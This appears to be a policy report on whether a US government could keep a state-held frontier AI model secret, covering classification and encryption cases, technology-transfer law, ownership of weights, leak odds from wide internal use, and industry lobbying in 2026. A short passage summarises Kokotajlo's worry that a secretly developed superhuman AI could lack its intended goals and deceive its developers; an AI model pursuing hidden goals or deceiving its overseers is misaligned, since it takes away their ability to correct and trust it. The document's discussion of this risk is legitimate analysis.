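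While the magazine appealed, the information began to appear elsewhere. In May a researcher at the public library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found similar material in reports that officials had declassified by mistake. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator describing how the bomb worked and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed the letter on 16 September. The government announced the next day that it would drop the case, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue.

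No appeals court decided whether the government can treat a private citizen's own ideas as born secret. The government won in the trial court and kept the article out of print for six months, but it dropped the case because other people had found or worked out much the same information.

A state-held model would be easier to protect than Morland's article in one way, because nobody could work out its exact weights by visiting libraries and interviewing scientists. The government would also have more reason to protect it. A reader of the article would still have needed plutonium and a weapons factory, while a thief could use stolen weights almost at once. But a rival developer could manage with different weights if its model could do the same things. Classification could not stop a foreign laboratory from training such a model, and once a comparable one was on sale, the government would find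 it hard to say what its secrecy was protecting.

### The encryption dispute

The government had a longer fight over encryption, the mathematical scrambling that keeps data private. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition. In 1994 it let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a printed book of encryption programs but not the same programs on a floppy disk.

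Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then President Clinton had moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged its new rules as well. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him, two to one.

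Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly does things and only occasionally expresses ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Software companies had a different complaint, that they could generally export only weak encryption while foreign customers could buy something better elsewhere. In 1995 a French researcher took about eight days to break a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. More than half of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

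The White House announced in September 1999 that it would loosen export controls on encryption. Under rules issued the following January, companies could export encryption products of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, and people could post public source code online if they notified the government. Junger's victory came three months after those rules, so it can't have caused them. Bernstein's might have contributed, since the Ninth Circuit ruling still stood when the White House made its announcement. (The court withdrew the ruling two weeks later to rehear the case, but never reheard it.) Commercial pressure probably mattered more, since the new rules let companies sell finished products around the world, which was much more than Bernstein and Junger had asked for.

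The two cases would help a company that wanted to publish its own model, though perhaps not much. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Courts also avoid these questions when they can. The Second Circuit (2020) dismissed a free-speech challenge to arms export licensing because the rules did not cover what the plaintiff, a law firm, planned to say.

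Someone who wanted the government's own model would have an even weaker case. Bernstein and Junger wanted to share programs they had written or collected, and the government was stopping them from speaking. The First Amendment does not generally require a government to hand over something it owns.

### What a later government could undo

If the state owned the model, an official would have ample legal grounds to refuse a company or an ally. The official could say that the weights were classified and that handing them over would be a crime. A statute like the Atomic Energy Act would make the refusal firmer, because the official could truthfully say that the decision was someone else's.

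A president who wanted to release the model could declassify it or rewrite the order under which it was classified. The Supreme Court said in Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988) that the president's authority over classified information comes from the Constitution, so the president does not need Congress's permission to use it. Export rules can change almost as quickly. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

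A statute would last longer, because repealing it takes a new law. Congress could require an independent board to approve any release, and a president who disagreed would have to persuade both houses to change the law or find a way around the board. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could abolish the board, order the project to share the model, or make the project's funding conditional on access for certain users.

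## Would a publicly funded project be obliged to share its results?

Since 1980 Congress has passed a series of laws to get federal research into outside use, which is known as technology transfer. Nobody who drafted the older laws had AI models in mind, so applying them to a state-held model takes some guesswork.

### A duty to "strive"

The broadest duty comes from the Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of Federal technology* section, the government has a "continuing responsibility" to ensure the full use of the results of its research spending. It "shall strive where appropriate" to transfer technology it owns or originated to state and local governments and the private sector. Weights trained by a federal laboratory would count as "technology" on any ordinary reading, but an official could lawfully refuse a transfer they thought inappropriate.

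The Act is much more specific about staff. Every federal laboratory must have a technology transfer office, with at least one full-time position if the laboratory has 200 or more technical employees. The office assesses which projects might have commercial uses and tells companies and local governments about them. Laboratory directors must ensure that transfer work counts in a scientist's favour in promotion decisions. Unless Congress exempted it, a national AI laboratory would therefore employ people to find outside users for its work, even if its leaders opposed release.

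A laboratory's transfer office may not "substantially compete" with similar services in the private sector. If one began selling hosted access to a government model, AI companies would probably cite this rule, although it binds the transfer office, not the whole laboratory.

In 1987 President Reagan ordered agencies to transfer more of their technology. The order, as reprinted in the U.S. Code, let the head of any agency withhold technology whose transfer would be "detrimental to the interests of national security", without requiring anyone else's approval.

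### Patents and private partners

The Bayh-Dole Act, also from 1980, lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own what they invent with federal money. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* section, the organisation reports the invention to the funding agency, decides within two years whether to keep ownership, and if so applies for a patent. The government gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention.

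An agency can restrict this right if the organisation is based abroad or controlled by a foreign government, or if an intelligence authority finds the restriction necessary to protect its activities. It can also restrict the right for inventions from nuclear weapons or naval reactor work at Energy Department sites mainly devoted to those programmes. Otherwise it has to show "exceptional circumstances" in which a restriction would better serve the Act's aims. These include commercial use, public availability and protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions", according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* page. An agency could argue that letting a dangerous training method spread would be unreasonable use, though the inventor could reply that suppressing it would be nonuse.

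The agency must put any such restriction in the funding agreement. In exceptional circumstances it must also send the commerce secretary a written justification within 30 days of the award. A government that wanted to keep an AI project's methods to itself would therefore have to plan for this before the research began.

Agencies also have "march-in rights", which let them force the owner of a federally funded invention to license it to someone else. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section allows this if the owner is not developing the invention, if health or safety needs are going unmet, if federal regulations on public use require it, or if a promise to manufacture in the United States has been broken. The agency decides whether any of these conditions is met, so a company that wants the invention cannot insist on a licence.

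The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 introduced cooperative research and development agreements, under which a laboratory and an outside partner work on a project together. The partner can contribute money, staff, equipment or intellectual property. The laboratory can contribute any of these except money. An agency "may permit" its laboratories to sign such agreements but does not have to. If a contractor runs the laboratory, the agency normally has 30 days to approve the agreement, reject it or ask for changes, and must explain a rejection in writing.

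Once a laboratory has signed, the partner has firmer rights. It can choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field of use, to anything the laboratory's employees invent under the agreement. The laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets. The agency can also protect commercially valuable results of the joint work from public records requests for up to five years, or up to 30 if they need that long to reach the market. Congress allowed this secrecy because companies are reluctant to invest in something their competitors can get for free. Frontier models lose their value so quickly that five years would usually cover a model's whole useful life. A law meant to move research out of government could therefore give a model to one company and keep it from everyone else.

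### NASA and government code

The U.S. Code's *Functions of the Administration* (2021) gives NASA a stronger instruction, to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its activities and their results. The wording dates from the 1958 law that created NASA. According to a Department of Justice article, Congress and President Eisenhower deliberately chose a civilian agency and a public programme, in contrast to Soviet secrecy.

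NASA's duty shows that Congress can make openness part of a strategic project's purpose, even during a race with a rival power. But the phrase "practicable and appropriate" gives NASA room to refuse, and it can withhold classified information. The duty also applies only to NASA, so Congress would have to write something similar into the law creating an AI project. Even then, a requirement to disseminate "information" widely might not oblige the project to hand over weights.

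The newest of these laws, the U.S. Congress' *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), or SHARE IT Act, covers software. It requires agencies to own the code written specially for them, store it in a public or private repository, and let federal employees elsewhere in government use it. Agencies can choose the private repository every time, as JD Supra's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code* points out, so the Act does not oblige them to publish any code.

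The Act has wide exemptions. It does not cover classified code, code primarily for national security systems or code from the intelligence agencies. An agency's chief information officer can also exempt code that export rules forbid the agency to share. Each agency must report its exemptions every year with a short justification, and Congress receives the reports, with a classified annex if necessary.

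### Who would own a laboratory's frontier model?

Suppose a nonprofit contractor runs an Energy Department laboratory and trains a frontier model there, mostly with federal money. An AI company joins through a cooperative research agreement and contributes engineers, chips and one of its earlier models, which the laboratory uses as a starting point.

Ownership would be easiest to settle for a new training method, if it could be patented. The contractor could normally keep title to a method its own scientists invented, and the company would have its option on an exclusive licence. The company would own a method that only its employees had invented. (If a for-profit company ran the laboratory, the U.S. Code would leave title to other statutes and the department's policy, though the government would still have its licence and march-in rights.) A contractor that kept title would have to apply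 for a patent, and the Patent Office normally publishes applications after 18 months, so part of the project's knowledge could become public unless the government imposed a secrecy order.

Whether the training code had to be shared would depend more on the contract. Under federal law, work that government employees produce as part of their jobs has no copyright, but the contractor's staff are not government employees, so their code could be copyrighted. The Energy Department's usual terms for laboratory operators give the government ownership of software first produced under the contract and let the operator claim copyright with the department's permission.

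The SHARE IT Act may not apply to this code. The Act covers code produced under an agency contract or "otherwise exclusively funded" by the government, and the company could argue that its contribution puts the project outside that definition. The Act also excludes a contractor's code unless the agency opened bidding for the contract at least 180 days after December 2024, and many laboratory contracts are older.

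The law is least settled on the weights. Bayh-Dole defines an invention as something that is or may be protectable under patent law. Patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and a list of numbers does not easily fit any of these. Weights also do not appear to be "source code", which the SHARE IT Act defines as commands in a programming language. However, the Act also requires agencies to share "artifacts" needed to deploy the code. The program that runs a model is useless without the model's weights, so another agency could reasonably claim that the weights are such an artifact. No court is publicly known to have decided this.

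Copyright may not cover the weights either. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it usually doesn't, because copyright requires a human author and developers don't control the individual numbers. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings is enough to make a developer an author.

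That leaves data as the most likely category, and the department's usual contract terms give the government ownership of data too. But owning data that isn't protected by patent or copyright mostly means having the only copy. The government could classify the weights and make users sign contracts. If the weights leaked, though, it might have no copyright claim against strangers who used them. A lack of copyright would let people reuse weights they already had, but wouldn't entitle them to a copy.

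The AI company might also object to release, as might writers and publishers whose work was in the training data. The company could say that the finished weights reveal trade secrets from its earlier model. If it were right, the laboratory would be forbidden to publish them. On the writers' and publishers' work, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the Copyright Act does not settle whether weights are a copy of it, and suggests that they may be if the work can reliably be reproduced from them. Officials who did not want to release the model could cite both problems.

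| Part of the project | Likely owner | Main pressure to share it | Main grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patentable training method | The contractor or the company, depending on who invented it | Patent publication and the company's licence option | Secrecy order, or a restriction in the funding agreement |
| Training code | The government, under the usual contract terms | SHARE IT Act, for federal employees only | Classification, an older contract, or the company's share of the funding |
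| Weights | Probably the government, as data | The general duty to "strive" | Classification, national security, the company's trade secrets |
| The company's earlier model | The company | None | Trade secrecy |

Almost everyone with a say over release would work for the president. The laboratory would propose agreements and the Energy Department would approve them. The department's chief information officer would rule on releasing code, and its classification officials would decide what was secret. The commerce secretary could object to how the department handled patent rights but only recommend a change.

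### Could anyone enforce these duties?

A company that sued for the weights would probably lose. The Supreme Court held in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004) that judges can compel an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but cannot supervise how well it pursues a general goal. Striving "where appropriate" to transfer technology is a general goal, so a judge might order a laboratory to open the transfer office the law requires, but would be very unlikely to order it to hand over a model.

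A citizen could file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. But the act exempts classified information and trade secrets, and the five-year protection for joint research could cover the weights even if they were not classified.

Only parties already inside the project would have enforceable rights. The contractor could defend its title to a patentable method, and the company could insist on the licence it had been promised. These laws would give foreign governments very little. Laboratories must give preference to businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture there. When a foreign-controlled company applies, they consider whether its government offers American organisations similar opportunities.

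The statutes therefore don't compel a government to release its model. They would still make withholding it harder, because technology transfer staff would keep looking for users, scientists would have a career interest in finding them, and a partner might have invested expecting a licence. The strength of this pressure would depend on the project's design. A classified project with no private partner would face little of this pressure, but it would also have to do without private companies' chips and engineers.

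### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing federal project is the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, which relies heavily on partners. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for the programme's shared platform to include AI agents and "domain-specific foundation models", large models for particular fields of science. It does not call for a general-purpose frontier model, and the government is not publicly known to have trained one under the programme. Genesis is therefore better evidence of how a federal AI project would share its work than of whether it could withhold a frontier model.

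The order requires outside partnerships to preserve the security of federal research assets and "maximize public benefit". The energy secretary must write standard agreements for cooperative research, data use and model sharing, along with policies on who owns and can sell the results, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Outside users must meet the "highest standards of vetting and authorization". Students and researchers can get access through competitive fellowships and internships, and officials are to identify opportunities to work with other countries "to the extent appropriate". Each year the secretary must report on users, partnerships and commercial results. The order states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so a university that failed the vetting could not rely on it in court.

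The programme grew quickly. Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026), and by October its first-year group had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) NASA joined in July (Taveau, *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery*, 2026), and more than a dozen federal agencies now take part. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who leads the mission, has had to rebut reports that his office was diverting other research money to it.

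Companies have been involved from early on. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams in one $293 million funding round had to include a private partner. Small teams did not have to, yet companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 awards. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

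For now, companies are giving the government access to their technology more than the reverse. If the Energy Department used the platform to train its own frontier model, hundreds of research teams would already have accounts, agreements and work in progress there. The department could lawfully refuse to let them use the new model, but some of those teams would include the companies that supply its chips and software.

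## Does use inside government amount to release?

A government could refuse every company and ally access to its model and still let a million of its own employees use it. The weights would stay on government machines, and the model would officially remain secret. But a million people would know roughly what it could do, and some of its output would reach people outside government. US policy favours this kind of wide internal use.

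### Access for every employee who could benefit

The goal comes from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, of which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an unofficial copy. The plan recommends requiring agencies, as far as practicable, to provide frontier language models and suitable training to "all employees whose work could benefit" from them. It also recommends a programme for quickly transferring advanced AI capabilities between agencies, and a "toolbox" of several models from which any agency could choose.

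The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of government, would run the toolbox. It already negotiates government-wide prices through the OneGov scheme, under which OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots for a dollar in August 2025. OpenAI signed a newer OneGov deal in September 2026. By then more than 70 percent of staff at the government's personnel office were using language models, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026).

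The plan doesn't bind agencies by itself. For civilian agencies, the binding rules come mostly from the Office of Management and Budget, which in April 2025 issued memoranda M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The White House (2025) presented them as a way to remove needless bureaucracy, although Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a lot of continuity with the Biden administration's rules. Agencies must still apply risk controls to "high-impact" uses such as medical diagnostics and biometric identification, and publicly disclose any waivers. These controls address harm from particular uses and don't limit how many officials may use a powerful model.

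Later rules have added to the memoranda. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to require political neutrality in their contracts for language models. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the GSA's own purchasing terms for AI took effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes industry groups had requested.

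The largest deployment is at the Pentagon, which launched a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million people on the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by the end of August, in a workforce of about 3 million. This total may include people who tried it only once, since the department has described its count as people who "have used" the platform.

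Access has often come more slowly than the policy suggests. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but service members didn't get it until the end of August. GPT-5.6 became available to civilian officials for government work about four weeks after its public release, according to Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

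These policies developed around models that anyone could buy, and they were meant to help officials catch up with the public. Giving a million employees a chatbot that is already publicly available reveals very little. The same policies would have a different effect if the government held a model that nobody else had.

### The directive of 5 June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum, sets current policy for military and intelligence agencies. In it, President Trump told these agencies to work with industry so that their staff could widely use the best frontier models "without delay". He gave them 120 days to speed up purchasing and start exchanging models across "enclaves" (separate secure networks).

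The directive mostly covers commercial models, but one provision would apply to a model the government built itself. Agencies may develop AI internally when commercial products are unsuitable, and must then make it available across the national security agencies "to support multiple missions where possible". The head of a state project who wanted to keep a model within a small team would have to explain why sharing it was not possible. They could point to the directive's requirement that AI systems be tested and controllable, and the directive gives nobody a right to sue for access, but the president, who had asked for speed, would judge the explanation.

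The directive also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. Under that policy, no company may be able to disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that personnel depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to restrict government use, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that most observers consider it a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year for reasons such as operational need, but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

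The reasoning would also apply to a state project, even though it isn't a company and has no contract to cancel. If a safety board inside the project wanted to withdraw a model that soldiers were using, defence officials could object that their people depended on it.

Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the directive and the executive order of 2 June as signs of a more cautious, custodial attitude to AI. That caution applied mostly to people outside government. Officials were to spread the strongest models quickly among themselves while being careful about who else got them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the government's early access under the June order as a "preview before the preview".

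### Agencies and Mythos

The government's use of Anthropic's Mythos models shows how strong demand from agencies can be. Since March, the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label, which no American company had received before according to Chatham House, had shut Anthropic out of military contracts. Yet by early June the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos in offensive cyber operations. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

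Other agencies also wanted the model, but Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that their technology chiefs had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use it. Two days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. This suggests that other parts of the agency kept access, at a time when Anthropic's ordinary customers had none.

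By early July, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, was reportedly using Mythos to scan government code. It was unclear how much code the agency had scanned, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A month later a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

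Security agencies evidently wanted Mythos enough to use it while the government was officially treating its maker as a risk. They wanted it for what it could do, so they would probably want a state-held model too. But the White House showed, by cutting off part of the NSA, that it can refuse agencies access, at least for a few weeks.

### What spreads, and in what order

A secret model's output is the first thing to get out. An official uses the model to draft a letter, analyse a contract or repair a program, and the result goes to someone without clearance. One letter gives away almost nothing, but software repairs can reveal more, because an expert can compare the old and new versions and work out what the flaw was. If an agency used a secret model to find flaws in commercial software, it would also have to report them to the manufacturers, who would wonder where a sudden run of excellent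 reports came from.

People then learn what the model can do. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a public hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Twelve days later an official confirmed to reporters that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment. Mythos's existence was already public, so Warner had less reason for discretion than he would with a secret model. But a project that depends on Congress for money has to tell some members what it has built, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a hearing. A foreign laboratory that hears of such a result learns that it is achievable, and can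 put more money into the same kind of work.

Contractors do a great deal of the government's technical work, and the Pentagon already counts them among GenAI.mil's users. A contractor's employees may later move to a rival firm or an AI developer, and although they can't legally pass on classified details, they will remember which approaches worked. Firms without access could also lose business to contractors that have it, and would soon want to know why.

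Dependence takes longer to develop. An office that uses the model every day may redesign its procedures around it, leave vacancies unfilled and let older software lapse. Losing the model would then damage the office's work, even if it managed without one a year earlier. An agency may also build its own way around a restriction, as civilian agencies did when the military limited the accuracy of GPS. Dependence gives officials a reason to oppose tighter controls after a leak, although it doesn't reveal secrets itself.

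The weights should be the last thing to leak, because users with hosted access never receive them. But wide use makes them somewhat harder to protect, because secure government networks are often physically separate. Officials on one network cannot reach a model running on another, so the project would have to install a copy of the weights on each, and every copy needs its own guards and administrators. The AI Action Plan calls for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and a model shared across many networks would need several such data centres.

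### How likely is a leak?

If each of 100,000 users independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a serious disclosure, the chance that none of them does so in a year is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one serious disclosure in a year is therefore about 63 percent, even though each user is very trustworthy.

For small risks, what matters is the expected number of disclosures, which is the number of users multiplied by the risk per user. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number). In the example the expected number is exactly one. The result changes a great deal with both inputs:

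| Users | Yearly risk per user: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.7 million (GenAI.mil in August 2026) | Over 99.99% | 82% | 16% |

The figure of 1 in 100,000 a year is an illustration and may be too high. Around four million Americans have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years, and at that rate they would cause about 40 serious disclosures a year. Publicly known leaks on the scale of Edward Snowden's in 2013 are years apart, though some disclosures never become public. A rate of 1 in a million or less seems more realistic for leaks that large. The original figure is probably far too low for smaller leaks, such as an employee telling a former colleague what the model can do.

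The 63 percent rises to more than 99 percent over five years and falls to 39 percent over six months. A frontier model may be ahead of its competitors for only months, so the government might need to keep each one secret for a fairly short time, though it would have to do so again with every new model.

The weakest assumption is that disclosures are independent. Users share software, managers and political grievances, so disclosures tend to cluster. If half of all years had no risk and the other half had double the risk, the average number of disclosures would stay the same, but the chance of at least one in a given year would fall from 63 to 43 percent. Each high-risk year would have two expected disclosures instead of one.

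Some risks hardly depend on the number of users. If foreign hackers had a 5 percent chance each year of breaking into the project itself, cutting the number of users from 100,000 to 1,000 would reduce the total risk from about 65 percent to 6 percent, but further cuts would barely lower it.

### Can the government contain internal use?

A careful government could reduce the risk per user and limit what each user can disclose. Hosted access stops ordinary users from leaking weights. The project could log every request, cap how many answers one account can collect, and investigate unusual activity. It could also give users narrow tools instead of direct access to the model. An official who submits code and gets back a list of flaws doesn't need to know which model found them, or that the same model can design a virus.

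Tens of thousands of people worked in the Manhattan Project's uranium plants without knowing what they were making. Soviet intelligence still obtained the bomb's design, because Klaus Fuchs and a few others at Los Alamos knew the important parts and passed them on. Dividing up knowledge in this way would similarly protect a model from most of its users, but not from the engineers who run it.

Internal use does not have to amount to release. A model that a few thousand analysts reach through logged, single-purpose tools could stay largely secret for as long as it was worth keeping secret. That is very different from the policy of giving frontier models to everyone whose work could benefit. A general-purpose assistant is useful because people can ask it anything, and they learn what it can do by asking. Logs also become harder to check as use grows. GenAI.mil's users wrote tens of millions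 of prompts in the platform's first six months. Even 20 million would be about 110,000 a day, so software would have to do most of the checking, and an insider who knew how it worked might get past it.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

All of this assumes that keeping a powerful model secret makes people safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks secrecy would make them less safe. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he expects the first developer of AGI to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would check whether those systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and each outside expert they consulted could leak the secret. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that does not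 have the goals its makers intended, run by people who believe it does. If the AI did have the intended goals, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He used to believe openness would speed up a dangerous race, but he now thinks rivals are already going about as fast as they can and will learn the important facts by spying. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposes that developers tell the public what their best systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking those systems are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models they use internally. He doesn't want developers to publish the weights.

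His point about the number of people checking is strong, and recent events give it some support. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5 within days of its launch, even though British government testers had spent a long time looking for a more general one. Decisions about safety are also already being made in private. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, August 2026) describes a new, largely confidential process between the White House and AI companies that could influence how advanced AI is developed.

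Kokotajlo is less convincing about the race. Stalin knew about the American bomb from his spies, but he made the Soviet programme a crash effort only in August 1945, after the United States had used the bomb on Japan. Public proof seems to have changed his priorities when secret reports had not. Openness might also do less to limit concentrated power than Kokotajlo hopes. One commenter on the essay argued that whoever chose the AI's goals would still hold the power, and that a government alerted by publicity could take over. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in the argument and even less confident in his specific proposals.

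Ordinary use by officials would not provide the scrutiny he wants. A procurement officer who drafts contracts with the model isn't testing whether it deceives its developers, and a security analyst who noticed something alarming could not publish it. A government that opened its model to a million employees but no outside researchers would therefore get little scrutiny while still running much of the risk of disclosure. Giving 10,000 outside researchers access would add some risk, but fewer of their disclosures would matter, because the model's abilities would already be public. Firms, voters and allies would then know what the government was keeping from them and have better grounds for demanding it.

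## How do domestic firms press for access?

When the government restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, American companies objected for different reasons. Developers wanted to sell their models, other businesses wanted to use them, and security firms said they needed them to defend networks. The groups also have different kinds of leverage.

| Group | What it can offer the government | What it can threaten |
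|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Engineers, chips, safety testing, shares in the company | Lower investment, lawsuits, campaign money for opponents |
| Businesses that use AI | Economic growth, tax revenue | Switching to foreign models, lawsuits like Legion's |
| Security firms | Repairs to vulnerable software, expert advice | Public blame after an attack |

### Developers and their investors

One objection came from Trump's adviser David Sacks. In late June he recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation". "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Two weeks before, Sacks had accused Anthropic of recklessly releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). These positions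 are compatible if he thought one model needed a repair but didn't want restrictions to become routine. Still, a government can't assume that people who support its first restriction will support a second.

Investors worried about revenue. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that a lasting restriction would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms", in a note quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the staged release of GPT-5.6 was "hugely bearish". Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* predicted that frontier models would become unprofitable to develop if every lab faced the same rule as Anthropic.

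The loss would depend on the length of the delay. If a model earns most of its money in the six months before a better one appears, a one-month delay costs the developer about a sixth of that income, or less if the government delays rival developers too. The restrictions ended too soon to test the gloomier predictions. OpenAI was reportedly considering postponing its stock market listing at the time, but Semafor links this to executives' concerns about SpaceX's volatile debut.

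Several of the people Axios interviewed preferred predictable rules to no rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought government involvement was important as long as it balanced safety with broad access.

Developers can also offer the government a share of their profits. OpenAI floated giving it a 5 percent stake, worth $42.6 billion, to ease tensions with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Such a stake would give officials a financial motive to approve releases, which a state project is supposed to lack. Threatening to move abroad would probably work less well, because the government could treat sending the weights abroad as an export, and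 the company would have to leave its American data centres behind.

### The cybersecurity letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter against the June restriction. The letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", was addressed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It had about 80 signatures at first, 126 when SC Media counted them, and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security, 21 chief executives and a former NSA official who had been responsible for the agency's use of AI.

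They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". In their view, the technique that had alarmed officials only made Fable 5 review code for security problems, which GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also do. They accepted that the government might regulate AI, but wanted regulation to rely on scientific evidence, a democratic process and transparent enforcement.

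Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since the classifier Anthropic added later also blocked harmless coding work more often. Stamos feared that American developers would now avoid building models that can do defensive research.

The letter had critics even among security experts. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, said that its statements contradicted each other and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway because Project Glasswing was so exclusive. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the restriction, criticised signatories who had previously called Mythos a threat and were now playing down what it could do. Playing down Mythos is in tension with opposing the restriction, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little by switching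 to them.

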